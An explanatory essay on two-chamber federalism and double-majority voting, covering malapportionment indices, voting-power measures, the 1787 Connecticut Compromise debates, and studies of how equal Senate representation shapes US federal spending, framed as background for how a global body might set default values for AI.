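# Two-Chamber Federalism as a Model for Global Decisions: Equal States, Equal People and the Default Values of AI

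## What a double majority is and how unequal representation is measured

A double majority is a voting rule that requires a decision to win two majorities, each counted differently. In a federation, a country whose constitution divides power between a central government and member states, these are usually a majority of the states and a majority of the people. The rule is also called the dual-key rule, after locks that open only with two keys. The United States Congress works roughly this way, since a bill must pass both a House of Representatives with seats allotted by population and a Senate with two members from every state. Switzerland and Australia amend their constitutions by referendums that need a majority of voters and a majority of cantons or states. The units in such a vote are the states, provinces, cantons or countries that each count as one body.

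When members with very different populations make decisions together, they have to settle whom to count. A world body that chose default values for AI systems would have to count countries, people or both. Default values determine how a system behaves on a contested matter when neither its user nor the business deploying it has given instructions.

### Why a federation might count both

James Madison's *The Federalist 62* (1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed US Constitution, is an early statement of the reasoning. Alexander Hamilton also claimed the essay, though historians generally attribute it to Madison. Madison argued that when people have merged into one nation, each district should have a share of the government in proportion to its size, whereas independent states that have only joined a league should have equal shares, however small they are. Because a federation is partly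 a nation and partly a league, he saw some reason to mix the two principles. But he wrote that equal representation in the Senate was the product of compromise, and he thought it superfluous to judge it by theory.

A two-chamber legislature can count both people and units by giving each chamber a veto. The lower chamber has seats in proportion to population, and the upper chamber gives each unit the same number, or nearly so. If a bill needs the consent of both, neither the representatives of most of the people nor those of most of the units can legislate alone. If only one chamber approves, the result is deadlock. This assumes symmetric chambers, which have equal or nearly equal powers, because an upper chamber that can only delay a bill has no veto.

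The second veto also adds little if the same party or interest controls both chambers. Madison argued that two chambers are less likely to combine for corrupt ends the more they differ in character, so he wanted to make them as different as good government allowed. Political scientists now call two chambers incongruent when their members are chosen in different ways, so that their majorities tend to differ.

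Madison conceded that the check might do harm as well as good, and that a special defence for small states would be more rational if they shared interests that set them apart from the other states. The second concession is significant because having a small population does not in itself give states a common interest. He answered that the larger states could defeat unreasonable obstruction through their power over public money, and that American governments suffered more from too many laws than from too few.

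### Measuring the gap between seats and people

Suppose a federation has five units, each with one seat in the upper chamber. The table shows each unit's population, the gap between its share of seats and its share of people, and its seats per person relative to the federation's average.

| Unit | Share of population | Share of seats | Gap (percentage points) | Seats per person, average = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
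| A | 52% | 20% | −32 | 0.38 |
| B | 20% | 20% | 0 | 1.00 |
| C | 14% | 20% | +6 | 1.43 |
| D | 9% | 20% | +11 | 2.22 |
| E | 5% | 20% | +15 | 4.00 |

Malapportionment is the general name for such gaps. The standard way of adding them up comes from Samuels and Snyder (2001), in *The Value of a Vote*, who measured malapportionment in 78 countries with an index that Loosemore and Hanby had introduced in 1971. If *s* is a unit's share of seats and *p* its share of population, then

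$$M = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |s_i - p_i|$$

In the example the gaps, ignoring their signs, are 32, 0, 6, 11 and 15. They sum to 64, and half of that gives an index of 32 percent. The sum is halved because it counts every misplaced seat twice, as a surplus in one unit and a shortfall in another. The index is therefore the share of seats that would have to move to make representation proportional. If the chamber had 100 seats, 20 for each unit, A would have to gain 6 seats from C, 11 from D and 15 from E. The index is zero when representation is exactly proportional, as it always is in a chamber elected by the whole country as a single constituency.

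The last column of the table is what Beramendi, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Distorted Democracies*, call the relative representation index. It shows who gains and who loses, which the malapportionment index does not. A high malapportionment index also doesn't imply a particular political tilt. In almost half of the legislatures that Beramendi and colleagues examined, overrepresented districts had more left-wing voters, contrary to the common belief that malapportionment always favours conservatives.

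Journalists and courts often prefer a simpler figure, the population of the largest unit divided by that of the smallest when both have the same number of seats. Here it is 52 divided by 5, or 10.4. Moran (2022), in *Engineered Majorities*, explains the ratio as the number of people in the largest district who together have the voting power of one person in the smallest. The ratio is easy to grasp but depends on only two units. If B grew to 33 percent of the population while C and D shrank to 5 percent each, the ratio would stay at 10.4, although the malapportionment index would rise from 32 to 45 percent.

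The index, too, can miss a change in how fairly seats are distributed. Kamahara, Wada and Kasuya (2021) show this in *Malapportionment in Space and Time* with four imaginary states of 1,000, 4,000, 15,000 and 80,000 people that share six seats. In one version, the state of 4,000 has three seats and the state of 15,000 has one. In another, these numbers are reversed, which is plainly fairer between those two states. The index is 63.3 percent both times, and the ratio between the extremes is 80 both times. The index doesn't change because both states hold more than their proportional share of seats in either version, so one state's surplus grows by as much as the other's shrinks. They prefer a divergence measure from statistics, which falls from 1.11 to 0.99 when the seats move. But they also found that this measure correlates strongly with the index across 408 real elections, so the simpler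 index is usually good enough for measuring the overall level of inequality.

None of these figures shows directly who can win a vote. Moran uses two others for that purpose.

The minimum population share is the smallest part of the population whose representatives can form a majority in the chamber. To find it, one adds up the populations of the units, starting with the smallest, until their seats make a majority. In the example, E, D and C control the upper chamber with three of its five seats, so the minimum population share is 5 + 9 + 14 = 28 percent.

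To find the minimum seat share, one instead starts with the largest unit, adds the next largest until the units hold more than half of the population, and counts their seats. Unit A alone holds more than half, so a majority of the people can end up with 20 percent of the seats. Moran developed this measure from a criticism of the US Senate by the legal scholar Sanford Levinson.

Both are worst cases that assume the units divide strictly by size, and C, D and E may well disagree with one another on most things. Moran's comparison of 49 upper chambers nevertheless suggests that a high malapportionment index is a better warning of distorted majorities than a high ratio between the extremes.

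All of the measures also depend on who counts as population. Samuels and Snyder mostly used residents, because most countries allot seats by census. Kamahara and colleagues used electors, because countries with the same number of residents can have quite different numbers of eligible voters. The choice matters most for a unit with many children or foreign residents, which has a larger share of the population by the census than by the electoral roll.

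### Whole populations or individual votes

The measures so far concern the chamber of units. The other half of a double majority, the count of people, can work in two ways that lead to different results.

One way to count population is block voting, in which each unit takes a single position and its entire population counts on that side. *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues, 2018) formally describes the rule as a pair of weighted voting systems. Every unit has a weight of 1 in the first system and a weight equal to its population in the second. Each system has its own threshold, and a proposal must reach both. The Council of the European Union, in which one minister votes for each member government, counts population this way.

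The other way is to count representatives or voters one by one, as lower chambers and referendums do. Suppose A sends 52 members to a lower chamber of 100, and 30 of them favour a bill while 22 oppose it. If members are counted individually, A contributes 30 votes, and the bill needs 21 more from the rest of the federation. Under block voting, A would contribute all 52, and the bill would already have its population majority.

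Block voting hides minorities inside the units. A government that narrowly won its election still casts a vote weighted by everyone it governs, including those who voted against it. If opinion in each unit splits almost evenly, units with 66 percent of the population can approve a proposal that only a little over 33 percent support.

Scholars also disagree about whether a block should carry its full population. Penrose, who began the mathematical study of voting power in 1946, thought that votes in proportion to population would give the spokesmen of large nations too much power. Later authors drew on his work to propose weights proportional to the square root of population, as in the Jagiellonian Compromise, which Kirsch and colleagues discuss. The argument is that one citizen's chance of tipping a national vote falls with the square root of the number of voters, so a delegate's power must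 grow with that square root to keep citizens equal. In the five-unit federation, A would then have about 35 percent of the total weight and E about 11 percent. The square-root argument assumes that citizens make up their minds independently. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) relies on a model in which opinions within a country move together, and in that model equal influence requires power in proportion to population. That assumption seems more realistic for many issues, since people who share a country often share opinions, though it is unlikely to hold for all.

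### The double majority in the five-unit federation

If the five units decide by double majority with block voting, a proposal passes when at least three units support it and those units contain more than half of the population.

The four units other than A have only 48 percent of the people between them, so A can always block. But A needs two partners to pass anything. Any three units can also block, since that leaves only two in favour. The least populous coalition that can win is A, D and E, with 52 + 9 + 5 = 66 percent of the people.

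Petróczy and Csató use two measures that help compare the rules. The decisiveness index is the share of all possible coalitions that can pass a proposal. Five units can form 32 coalitions, counting the empty one. The Shapley–Shubik index measures a member's power as the probability that its arrival turns a losing coalition into a winning one when units join in random order. The table shows both indices for the example.

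| Rule | Winning coalitions | Decisiveness index | Least populous winning coalition | Power of A | Power of each other unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of units | 16 of 32 | 50% | C, D, E (28%) | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of population, in blocks | 16 of 32 | 50% | A alone (52%) | 100% | 0% |
| Double majority, in blocks | 11 of 32 | 34% | A, D, E (66%) | 60% | 10% |

Under a population majority in blocks, A is a dictator in the technical sense, because its vote settles every question regardless of how the units with the other 48 percent of the people vote. Under a majority of units, three small units can overrule everyone else. The double majority removes both possibilities, but it makes change harder by reducing the number of winning coalitions from 16 to 11. It also gives B and E exactly the same power, even though B has four times the population, because neither can supply a population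 majority without A and each counts as one unit.

If representatives' votes in the population count are counted individually, A's veto depends on its members voting together. Three defectors from A and all 48 representatives from the other units would form a majority of 51 out of 100, and the bill could then pass the upper chamber by four seats to one.

The European Union limits the single-unit veto differently, by requiring at least four states to form a blocking minority. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* page, a normal proposal needs the support of at least 55 percent of the member states, now 15 of 27, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. If fewer than four states vote against, the population condition no longer applies. If the five-unit federation similarly required at least two units to block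 a proposal, B, C, D and E could pass one over A's objection with 48 percent of the people.

Petróczy and Csató calculate a decisiveness index of 13.2 percent for the Council. The index is best used to compare voting rules. It does not predict the share of proposals that will pass, because it treats every coalition as equally likely, whereas real governments negotiate and tend to agree with their usual allies. Petróczy and Csató also do not claim that a higher figure is always better, since a body that can assemble a majority in many ways may also reverse itself more often.

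The fallback is the policy that applies if a proposal falls short of either majority, perhaps the existing law or no rule at all. Requiring a double majority makes the fallback more likely to apply, which gives the side that prefers the fallback an advantage in bargaining.

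## The Constitutional Convention of 1787 and the Connecticut Compromise

The Articles of Confederation, in force since 1781, gave each American state one vote in a single-chamber Congress. In the summer of 1787, twelve of the thirteen states sent delegates to Philadelphia to repair this system. If the delegates failed, the Articles would remain in force and the small states would keep their equal votes, so they had less reason to give way than Virginia or Pennsylvania. Their advantage was limited because Congress could not make the states pay their share of its costs, and many delegates expected it to collapse.

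The Connecticut Compromise produced the present House and Senate. It is named after the home state of Roger Sherman and Oliver Ellsworth, who did most to bring it about. Much of what historians know about the debate comes from notes by Madison, a Virginia delegate and a leading opponent of equal votes for the states. He later revised the notes, so they are not a neutral transcript.

### The Virginia and New Jersey plans

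Edmund Randolph of Virginia introduced the Virginia Plan on 29 May. It proposed a national legislature of two chambers, with each state's votes based on its financial contributions or number of inhabitants.

David Brearley and William Paterson of New Jersey attacked this rule on 9 June. In the Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention*, which reproduces Madison's notes beside those of other delegates, Brearley calculates from the states' financial quotas that Virginia would have 16 votes out of 90 and Georgia one. He feared that Virginia, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania would decide everything. But he also thought it unfair for Georgia to have as many votes as Virginia. The only remedy he saw was to erase the existing borders and divide the country into thirteen equal parts.

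Paterson argued that the states had sent delegates to amend a confederacy, and that a confederacy consists of sovereign members, who must be equal. He compared large states to rich citizens, who contribute more than poor ones because they have more to protect, but don't get more votes. He said New Jersey would never join on Virginia's terms, because it would be swallowed up.

James Wilson of Pennsylvania asked why it should take 150 Pennsylvanians to balance 50 people from New Jersey if votes were based on persons rather than property. He argued that a man gives up his natural sovereignty when he enters civil society, and that a state must do the same when it joins a federal government. If the small states refused to confederate on this plan, he said, Pennsylvania would refuse any other. Paterson's comparison holds only if a state counts as one voter, as a citizen does, and that was the point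 in dispute.

Two days later Sherman proposed seats by population in the first chamber and one vote for each state in the second. According to Madison's record for *Monday, June 11*, the convention rejected equal votes in the second chamber by six states to five. On 15 June Paterson offered the New Jersey Plan, which kept a single chamber with equal votes but gave Congress new powers, including the power to tax imports and regulate trade. The convention rejected it four days later. On 29 June it confirmed, by six states to four, that the first chamber would abandon the Confederation's voting rule, so the small states could now hope for equality only in the second chamber.

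### What the delegates argued

Ellsworth moved the same day to give each state an equal vote in the second chamber. According to Madison's record for *Friday, June 29*, Ellsworth called the union partly national and partly federal, an idea *The Federalist 62* took up the following year. He argued that seats by population in one chamber and equal votes in the other would protect the large and small states from each other. He also thought the convention should honour the Articles' promise of equality among the states. He preferred to do half the good that was possible rather than nothing.

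Wilson answered the next day. According to Madison's record for *Saturday, June 30*, he estimated that the seven smallest states, a majority of the thirteen, contained 24 ninetieths of the people, or about 27 percent. He asked whether the delegates were forming a government for men or "for the imaginary beings called States". Ellsworth replied that a minority with equal votes in only one chamber could not rule the majority, but could save itself from destruction. Wilson had already conceded that the small states could not pass laws alone, but he said this removed only half of the objection, because a government can also fail by doing too little, as the Confederation had.

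On 14 July Ellsworth asked Wilson whether he had ever seen a good measure fail in Congress because it lacked a majority of states. Madison's notes record no answer. The question was fair because the Articles required nine states for important measures and all thirteen for amendments. The paralysis of the old Congress was therefore weak evidence about which measures would fail if they needed only a simple majority of states.

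Madison thought that with equal votes, a majority of the states could do more than block bills. It could extort concessions in return for passing necessary bills, and it could impose its wishes through any powers that only the second chamber held. The Senate later gained powers of this kind over treaties and appointments.

Gunning Bedford of Delaware gave the most heated speech. He said that the large states were pursuing their interests while believing they were right, and that if they dissolved the Confederation, the small states would find "some foreign ally, of more honor and good faith". Rufus King of Massachusetts rebuked him for it. Bedford explained on 5 July that he had meant foreign creditors, who would prefer to deal with states that kept their commitments. The large states' side made threats too. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania said that the sword would unite the country if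 persuasion did not.

Benjamin Franklin suggested varying the voting rule by subject. States would vote equally on appointments and on matters that affected their sovereignty, and in proportion to their contributions when Congress raised or spent money. The delegates did not take this up.

### From the tied vote to the compromise

The convention tied five states to five on Ellsworth's motion on 2 July. Madison's record for *Monday, July 2* shows that the result depended on individual delegates. Daniel of St. Thomas Jenifer of Maryland was absent, so Luther Martin, a strong supporter of equal votes, cast the state's vote alone. Abraham Baldwin of Georgia had said three days earlier that he would oppose the motion, but he voted for it and split his delegation. If he had opposed it, the motion would have lost six to five, as it had in June.

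Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina then proposed a committee with one member from each state to find a compromise. Wilson objected that the committee would decide by the voting rule in dispute. Madison expected only delay. The convention elected Bedford, Paterson, Martin and Ellsworth to the committee, but neither Wilson nor Madison. Sherman later replaced Ellsworth, who was ill.

The committee reported on 5 July. It proposed that each state have one member in the first chamber for every 40,000 inhabitants, with enslaved people counted at three fifths, and an equal vote in the second chamber. Bills to raise or spend money would have to start in the first chamber, and the second could not amend them. Madison wrote in a footnote, reproduced by the Quill Project, that committee members who opposed equal votes barely acquiesced, while the other members thought they had won their point.

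The same footnote describes a different proposal by Sherman. Each state would have an equal vote in the second chamber, but no decision there would stand unless the states in favour also contained a majority of the country's inhabitants. This was a double majority inside a single chamber, with each state's whole population counted on the side the state voted for. It would have met Wilson's objection to decisions by a minority, but it would also have given the large states a veto in both chambers. The committee did not discuss it much and did not approve it. A similar condition had been proposed for the Articles of Confederation in 1777.

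On 14 July Charles Pinckney, also of South Carolina, made a last attempt at a middle course by proposing a second chamber of 36 members, with five for Virginia and one each for Delaware and Rhode Island. Madison called it a reasonable compromise, but it lost by six states to four.

Two days later the convention approved the whole report, with amendments. The table compares the main votes on equality in the second chamber, including those in Teaching American History's *Saturday, July 7* and Madison's record for *Monday, July 16*.

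| Date | For equal votes | Against | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June | Connecticut, New York, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland | Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Virginia, North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia | None |
| 2 July | Connecticut, New York, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland | Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Virginia, North Carolina, South Carolina | Georgia |
| 7 July | Connecticut, New York, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland, North Carolina | Pennsylvania, Virginia, South Carolina | Massachusetts, Georgia |
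| 16 July | Connecticut, New Jersey, Delaware, Maryland, North Carolina | Pennsylvania, Virginia, South Carolina, Georgia | Massachusetts |

By the last vote, New York's delegates had left, New Hampshire's had not arrived, and Rhode Island had never sent any. In the Massachusetts delegation, Elbridge Gerry and Caleb Strong voted for the compromise, while King and Nathaniel Gorham voted against it. If either Gerry or Strong had voted no, the states would have tied again.

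### The effect of the convention's own voting rule

Delaware counted as much as Virginia in each of these votes, so the small states were using the equal voting power that they wanted the new constitution to preserve.

According to Madison's notes, in Max Farrand's 1911 edition, Gouverneur Morris and other Pennsylvanians wanted the large states to refuse the small ones an equal vote in the convention. They made their case before the convention had a quorum, arguing that an equal vote would let the small states block any good system of government. The Virginians stopped the plan because they feared it would cause a fatal quarrel. They also wrongly expected the small states to give up equality more readily during the deliberations than at the start, when giving it up would have left them defenceless.

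Equal voting among the states began as a temporary measure in 1774, when the colonies met in Congress and gave each colony one vote because they had no means of measuring each colony's importance. The Articles of Confederation kept the rule. Gerry, who sat in Congress when it drew up the Articles, said he had voted for equality there against his judgment, under the pressure of public danger and the obstinacy of the smaller states. The convention then used equal voting in its own proceedings and adopted it for the Senate.

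The Convention's voting rule turned a clear defeat into a tie on 2 July. The House seats that the resolution of 16 July allotted to each state can serve as rough population weights. If each delegation's vote had counted for its state's number of seats, with divided delegations splitting theirs, the motion of 2 July would have lost by 37.5 to 23.5. The compromise of 16 July would have lost by 30 to 25. New York's six seats could have reversed that second result, to 31 against 30, and Randolph thought New York would probably have supported equality. But by then North Carolina had changed sides and Massachusetts had split. Fear of what would follow a failed convention probably moved some of the votes that broke the tie. Strong and Gerry had both warned that the Union might break up without an agreement, as had Hugh Williamson of North Carolina in milder terms.

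The large states also could not force any state to join, and voting by population would not have changed that. Gorham doubted that the small states could safely stay out, since an independent Delaware would be at Pennsylvania's mercy. The large states never tested whether he was right. On the morning of 17 July several of their delegates met to discuss whether to propose a constitution of their own, but they could not agree. Madison thought the meeting probably convinced the small states that they had nothing more to fear.

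Some supporters of equal votes did argue from principle. Sherman said he wanted equality less for the small states than for the state governments, which he thought could not survive without representation and a veto in the national government. Wilson replied that large states were just as attached to their own existence, so protecting state governments did not require equal votes. Wilson seems right on this point. The principle that states deserve representation justifies a chamber of states, but their equal votes owed more to the starting rule and the small states' threat to leave.

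### The linked bargains

The House of Representatives did not count people equally either. On 11 June Wilson had moved to apportion its seats by the number of free inhabitants plus three fifths of "all other persons", which meant enslaved people. Congress had already recommended this ratio for dividing costs among the states. Gerry asked why enslaved people, whom southern law treated as property, should count towards representation any more than the cattle and horses of the North, but the motion passed by nine states to two. On 16 July the delegates approved the same ratio, by reference to Congress's recommendation, in the resolution that gave states equal votes in the Senate. The three-fifths clause gave the slave states extra House seats by counting people who could not vote.

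The small states presented the rule on money bills as their concession in return for equality. Madison denied that it was a concession. He argued that if seven states in the second chamber wanted a money bill, they could surely find a member from one of those states to introduce it in the first chamber, and they could pass amendments along privately. Gerry, however, called the rule the cornerstone of the bargain. The final Constitution kept little of the original concession. Bills for raising revenue must start in the House, but the Senate may amend them.

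Gerry also wanted senators to vote as individuals. In the old Congress each delegation cast a single vote, and he thought individual voting would prevent delays and give the chamber a more national spirit. Sherman had no objection. The Quill Project records that on 23 July the convention considered a resolution for members who would "vote per capita". It rejected a proposal for three members per state by nine votes to one and agreed unanimously on two. States therefore have equal representation in the Senate but do not vote as blocks. A state's two senators can cancel each other out, and a majority of senators need not correspond to a majority of state delegations.

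The last bargain protected the others from later majorities. Article V of the Constitution normally allows an amendment once two thirds of both chambers propose it and three quarters of the states ratify it. But no state can lose its equal suffrage in the Senate without its own consent, however many others agree. The clause does not cover its own repeal, which leaves open whether an ordinary amendment could remove it first.

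Madison warned on 14 July that the inequality would grow as new states joined with equal votes. The first census, in 1790, counted about 748,000 people in Virginia and 59,000 in Delaware, a ratio of nearly 13 to 1. In the 2020 census, California had about 39.5 million and Wyoming 577,000, a ratio of about 69 to 1. The delegates had made their bargain among states that were much less unequal in size, and Article V extended it to later states.

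### Was the real division between large and small states?

Madison disagreed. On 30 June he said that the states' interests differed mainly because of climate and, above all, because some had slaves and others did not. He saw the main division as between North and South, and argued that if any group needed a defensive power, both sections should have it. He had considered apportioning seats in one chamber by the number of free inhabitants and in the other by the number of all inhabitants, counting enslaved people in full. This would have given the North the advantage in the first chamber and the South the advantage in the second.

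Historians disagree about how much weight to give such remarks. Farrand, who edited the convention's records, thought writers had exaggerated slavery's importance in the debates because Madison's notes first appeared in 1840, when slavery dominated American politics. As Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2022) points out, recent historians have rejected that judgment.

The legal historian Mary Sarah Bilder agrees that slavery was central but reads Madison's argument partly as a tactic. In *What Did the Constitutional Convention Do with Slavery?* (2017), she argues that he hoped to unite Virginia, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania with the Carolinas and Georgia against equal votes for the states. He persuaded delegates that the country was divided between North and South and encouraged southerners to put the protection of slavery first, but he never won a solid majority against equality. Madison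 also had a regional interest in opposing equal votes, because he counted eight northern states and only five southern ones but expected the two regions' populations to become more balanced.

Neither account fully explains the final vote. Connecticut, North Carolina and South Carolina were each to have five seats in the House, yet Connecticut and North Carolina voted for equality in the Senate and South Carolina voted against it. Georgia, with three seats, also voted against it. Bedford argued that Georgia and the Carolinas expected to grow. If so, the states were divided by future as well as present size. The South was also split, with Maryland and North Carolina supporting the compromise and Virginia, South Carolina and Georgia opposing it.

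Madison may still have been right that the states would divide between North and South, not by size, once Congress began to legislate. Size clearly mattered when the states were deciding how many votes each should have, but it gave Delaware and Georgia few common interests afterwards. His own plan would have matched the second veto more closely to that division. It would also have given slaveholding states the advantage in one chamber by counting in full the people they enslaved.

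## What the United States Senate does to spending and policy

Madison feared that states would use their equal votes to extort concessions. Money is the easiest concession to trace because federal accounts show how much each state receives. Many researchers have therefore asked whether small states get more federal money per person than large ones, and whether the Senate is the reason. A few have also asked which bills and appointments would have turned out differently if senators' votes had been more proportional to population.

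### Why a small state's votes cost less

Frances Lee (2000), in *Senate Representation and Coalition Building in Distributive Politics*, argues that all senators' votes are equally valuable to someone building a coalition, but some cost more to win than others. For example, a senator who is a few votes short of a majority for a spending bill could add a benefit worth $100 to every resident of another state. Based on the 2020 census, that would cost about $58 million for Wyoming and almost $4 billion for California, yet either state would bring two votes.

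How much cheaper the small state's votes are depends on what the money buys. Knight (2004), in *Legislative Representation, Bargaining Power, and the Distribution of Federal Funds*, writes the cost of winning all of a state's votes as

$$C_s = \beta N_s^{\gamma}$$

Here *N* is the state's population, β is the same for every state, and γ measures how much residents compete for the benefit. For cash payments γ is 1, because a dollar paid to one person is not available to another. For a benefit that any number of people can enjoy equally, γ is 0. California's two votes would cost about 69 times as much as Wyoming's if γ were 1, about 8 times as much if it were 0.5, and the same if it were 0. Even if γ were 0, projects of equal cost would give Wyoming far more money per resident.

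Small states also have more opportunities per resident to write spending bills. Senators draft these bills in the Appropriations Committee, and a state with half a million people has two senators who might sit on it, the same number as a state with 39 million.

### Why it matters who drafts the bill

These arguments leave out the House of Representatives, which must also approve the bill. House districts have roughly equal populations, so nobody can cheaply assemble a majority there from small states alone.

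*Bargaining in Bicameral Legislatures* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ting, 2003) studies this problem with a mathematical model of bargaining over a budget. In the model's first version, the House writes the bill and the Senate can accept or reject it but not amend it. Every House member can then expect the same amount of money, regardless of their state's size. Unequal voting power in the Senate therefore does not by itself produce unequal spending.

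They found that small states can gain an advantage if the Senate writes the bill, if the Senate needs more than a simple majority, or if the money cannot be divided finely. All three conditions occur in Congress. The Senate can amend spending bills, it normally needs 60 of 100 votes to end debate on a bill, and a military base has to go to one place.

*Bargaining and Bicameralism* (Parameswaran, 2018) reaches the opposite result with another bargaining model. In a single chamber, representatives from the same state have no inherent reason to act together. With a second chamber, each state's senators can coordinate its representatives, which helps large states because they have more representatives. The direction of the effect therefore depends on assumptions about how legislators bargain and can be settled only with spending data.

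### Estimates from the whole budget and from aid formulas

In an influential 1995 study, Cary Atlas and three other economists compared federal spending per person across the states every second year from 1972 to 1990, and found that it rose with the number of senators per person. *Why Do Small States Receive More Federal Money?* (2013), by Larcinese, Rizzo and Testa, reports that in 1990 unequal representation was worth $1,148 per person to Wyoming compared with California, or about a third of all federal spending in Wyoming. If Senate seats had been allocated by population, California would have gained $25 billion.

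*The Political Determinants of Federal Expenditure at the State Level* (Hoover and Pecorino, 2005) confirmed the main result with more detailed data for 1983 to 1999. The effect was strongest for procurement, the goods and services the government buys. But both studies relied on the association between federal spending and senators per person, and small states differ from large ones in many other ways.

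In *Representation and public policy* (1998), Lee looked for the effect where Congress has more control over who gets the money, using data on domestic assistance programmes from 1983 to 1990, with 350 observations of states. Most distributive programmes benefited a majority of states, often an overwhelming one. Overrepresented states tended to receive more per person, most clearly in programmes whose formulas Congress writes. This fits the coalition-cost argument, since a legislator can use a formula to bring in many states whose support costs little, for example by guaranteeing every state a minimum grant.

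But the effects were small. Knight converted Lee's results into elasticities, which give the percentage change in money per person when senators per person rise by one percent. The elasticity was below 0.01 for redistributive spending. Across twelve policy areas it ranged from −0.05 to 0.10, and the relationship was statistically significant in only six.

Lee and Bruce Oppenheimer extended this work in their 1999 book *Sizing Up the Senate*. Using seven years of data on programmes that made up 56 percent of the federal budget, they argued that small states secure favourable funding formulas. According to Larcinese and colleagues, the book's estimates were much smaller than those of Atlas and his co-authors, partly because it left out the rest of the budget. Lee and Oppenheimer also did not adjust for permanent differences between states, such as the amount of federal land or the number of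 military bases.

Larcinese and colleagues summarise Lee's finding that, between 1956 and 1998, the Senate passed highway funding formulas more favourable to small states than the House's. In the highway laws of 1991 and 1998, the final allocations also closely matched what small-state senators wanted.

The House may resist less in such cases because its members have little to gain from formulas. Lee points out in *Different Constituencies, Different Priorities* that senators can claim credit for money that goes to a whole state, while House members prefer projects in their own districts. *Distributive Politics of Grants-in-Aid* suggests that the small-state advantage may be larger in grants to states, both for this reason and because a formula that helps one small state usually helps the others.

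### Comparing House and Senate projects

Knight could compare the chambers directly because Citizens Against Government Waste, a private group that campaigns against wasteful spending, had catalogued the earmarks in the spending bills for 1995 to 2003. Earmarks are sums that Congress assigns to particular projects. The catalogue covered 37,336 projects and, for many of them, listed both the state and the sponsoring chamber.

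He began with the same kind of broad spending data that earlier researchers had used, then narrowed the comparison step by step.

| What Knight compared | Elasticity of money per person |
|---|---|
| Almost all federal spending, across states | 0.05 |
| All earmarks, across states | 0.54 |
| Earmarks sponsored by the Senate, across states | 0.95 |
| House and Senate earmarks within the same state | 1.04 |

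The last comparison is the most convincing. Wyoming is rural and has few people whichever chamber is spending the money, so these traits cannot easily explain why a state does better in Senate projects than in House projects. An elasticity of one would mean that every state received about the same total from the Senate, regardless of population.

Knight calls the 0.05 estimate for broad spending economically weak. But Wyoming has so many more senators per person than California that even an effect this small would give Wyoming roughly a fifth more money per person under his linear model.

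He estimated that seats on the Appropriations Committee explained 43 percent of the advantage and that the lower cost of small states' votes explained another 43 percent. The evidence for the vote-cost explanation is weaker than that figure suggests, because states with small populations were not significantly more likely to receive projects when they had no seat on the relevant committee. Senators may also seek committee seats that control spending their states especially want, but Knight found a similar effect of membership when he adjusted for this.

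The comparison assumes that the House and Senate choose their projects independently and then combine the lists. Knight could not test this fully because the catalogue excluded projects that Congress dropped during the final negotiations. In one bill he checked, more than 80 percent of the projects from each chamber's version survived.

Earmarks are also a small part of the budget, at about $23 billion in 2003, or roughly one percent of federal spending. Congress has much less freedom to move pensions and health benefits between states, because these depend mainly on where eligible people live. Knight therefore limits his conclusion to spending whose location Congress can influence.

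### How much of the advantage is slow population growth

Larcinese and colleagues challenged the larger estimates for the whole budget, objecting mainly to the measure that most of these studies use, senators per person. Every state has two senators, so this measure is two divided by the state's population. The economic historian John Wallis had remarked that the inverse of population could equally stand for state flags per person. Higher spending per person in states with more senators per person could result from Senate votes, but it could also result from the fixed cost of running an office or building a road where few people live.

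Researchers often try to remove such differences by comparing each state with itself over time. This creates another problem, because a state's number of senators per person changes only when its population does. If the population doubles and federal money is slow to follow, spending per person falls at the same time as representation per person. Losing representation then appears to reduce spending, even if the Senate has no influence on it.

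Federal funding often lags behind changes in state populations. Some formulas guarantee a state at least a given proportion of its previous grant, and others limit how fast a grant can rise. Many formulas use old census figures. Nevada's population tripled between 1978 and 2002, while West Virginia's hardly changed.

Larcinese and colleagues analysed spending in the 48 contiguous states over those years. They found no significant effect of senators per person when they compared states with one another, but a large effect when they compared each state with itself over time. The effect was strong for payments to individuals, which senators can hardly steer, and absent for defence spending, over which they have more influence. One would expect the opposite if senators were directing the money.

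Adding an index of each state's population growth since 1978 cut the coefficient on senators per person by about half, from 0.345 to 0.180. Most of small states' remaining advantage was in defence, and the overall effect of population size on non-defence spending was no longer statistically significant. The advantage in formula grants also disappeared. Fast growth reduced federal money per person in large and small states alike. Nevada, the fastest-growing state, lost about $166 per person a year in 1983 dollars, or 5 percent of its federal money.

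Senate representation accounts for at most the remaining half, because that half also includes any savings that large states make by providing services on a bigger scale.

Their adjustment could also remove some of the Senate's real influence. Senators from slow-growing states have a reason to write guarantees that protect old grants, and Lee and Oppenheimer thought that small states did this. Larcinese and colleagues answer that a state's size and growth are not closely related, since Nevada was small and grew fast while New York was large and grew slowly. That makes it unlikely that the guarantees are mainly the work of small states, but it does not rule out a role for the Senate.

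A change in the voting rule itself would provide better evidence. The Senate has had no such change, but state legislatures did after *Baker v. Carr*, the 1962 Supreme Court decision that opened the way for courts to order equal districts. Knight cites a study by Ansolabehere, Alan Gerber and Snyder that found the new districts moved about $7 billion a year from overrepresented counties to underrepresented ones. Unequal seats clearly can redirect public money. For the federal budget, the evidence supports a large Senate effect on earmarks and a much smaller and less certain one on spending as a whole.

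### Recounting 804 Senate votes

Spending is easier to measure than influence over laws, because nobody can observe how Congress would have voted with a different Senate. To estimate that influence, *The Conservative Policy Bias of US Senate Malapportionment* (Johnson and Miller, 2022) recounts past votes with different weights.

To give larger states more weight in Senate votes, researchers calculated how many seats each state would have if every state got one of the 100 seats and the other 50 were distributed by population, using the method that allots House seats. If a state would have had *N* seats, they multiplied the vote of each of its two senators by *N*/2. Pennsylvania would have had four seats in 2009, so each of its senators' votes counted twice. Each senator from a state that would have had one seat counted as half a vote.

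These weights still favoured small states. The 21 smallest had 11.3 percent of the population but kept 21 percent of the votes. Under the 2010 census, the nine largest states gained 27 seats and the 26 smallest lost 26.

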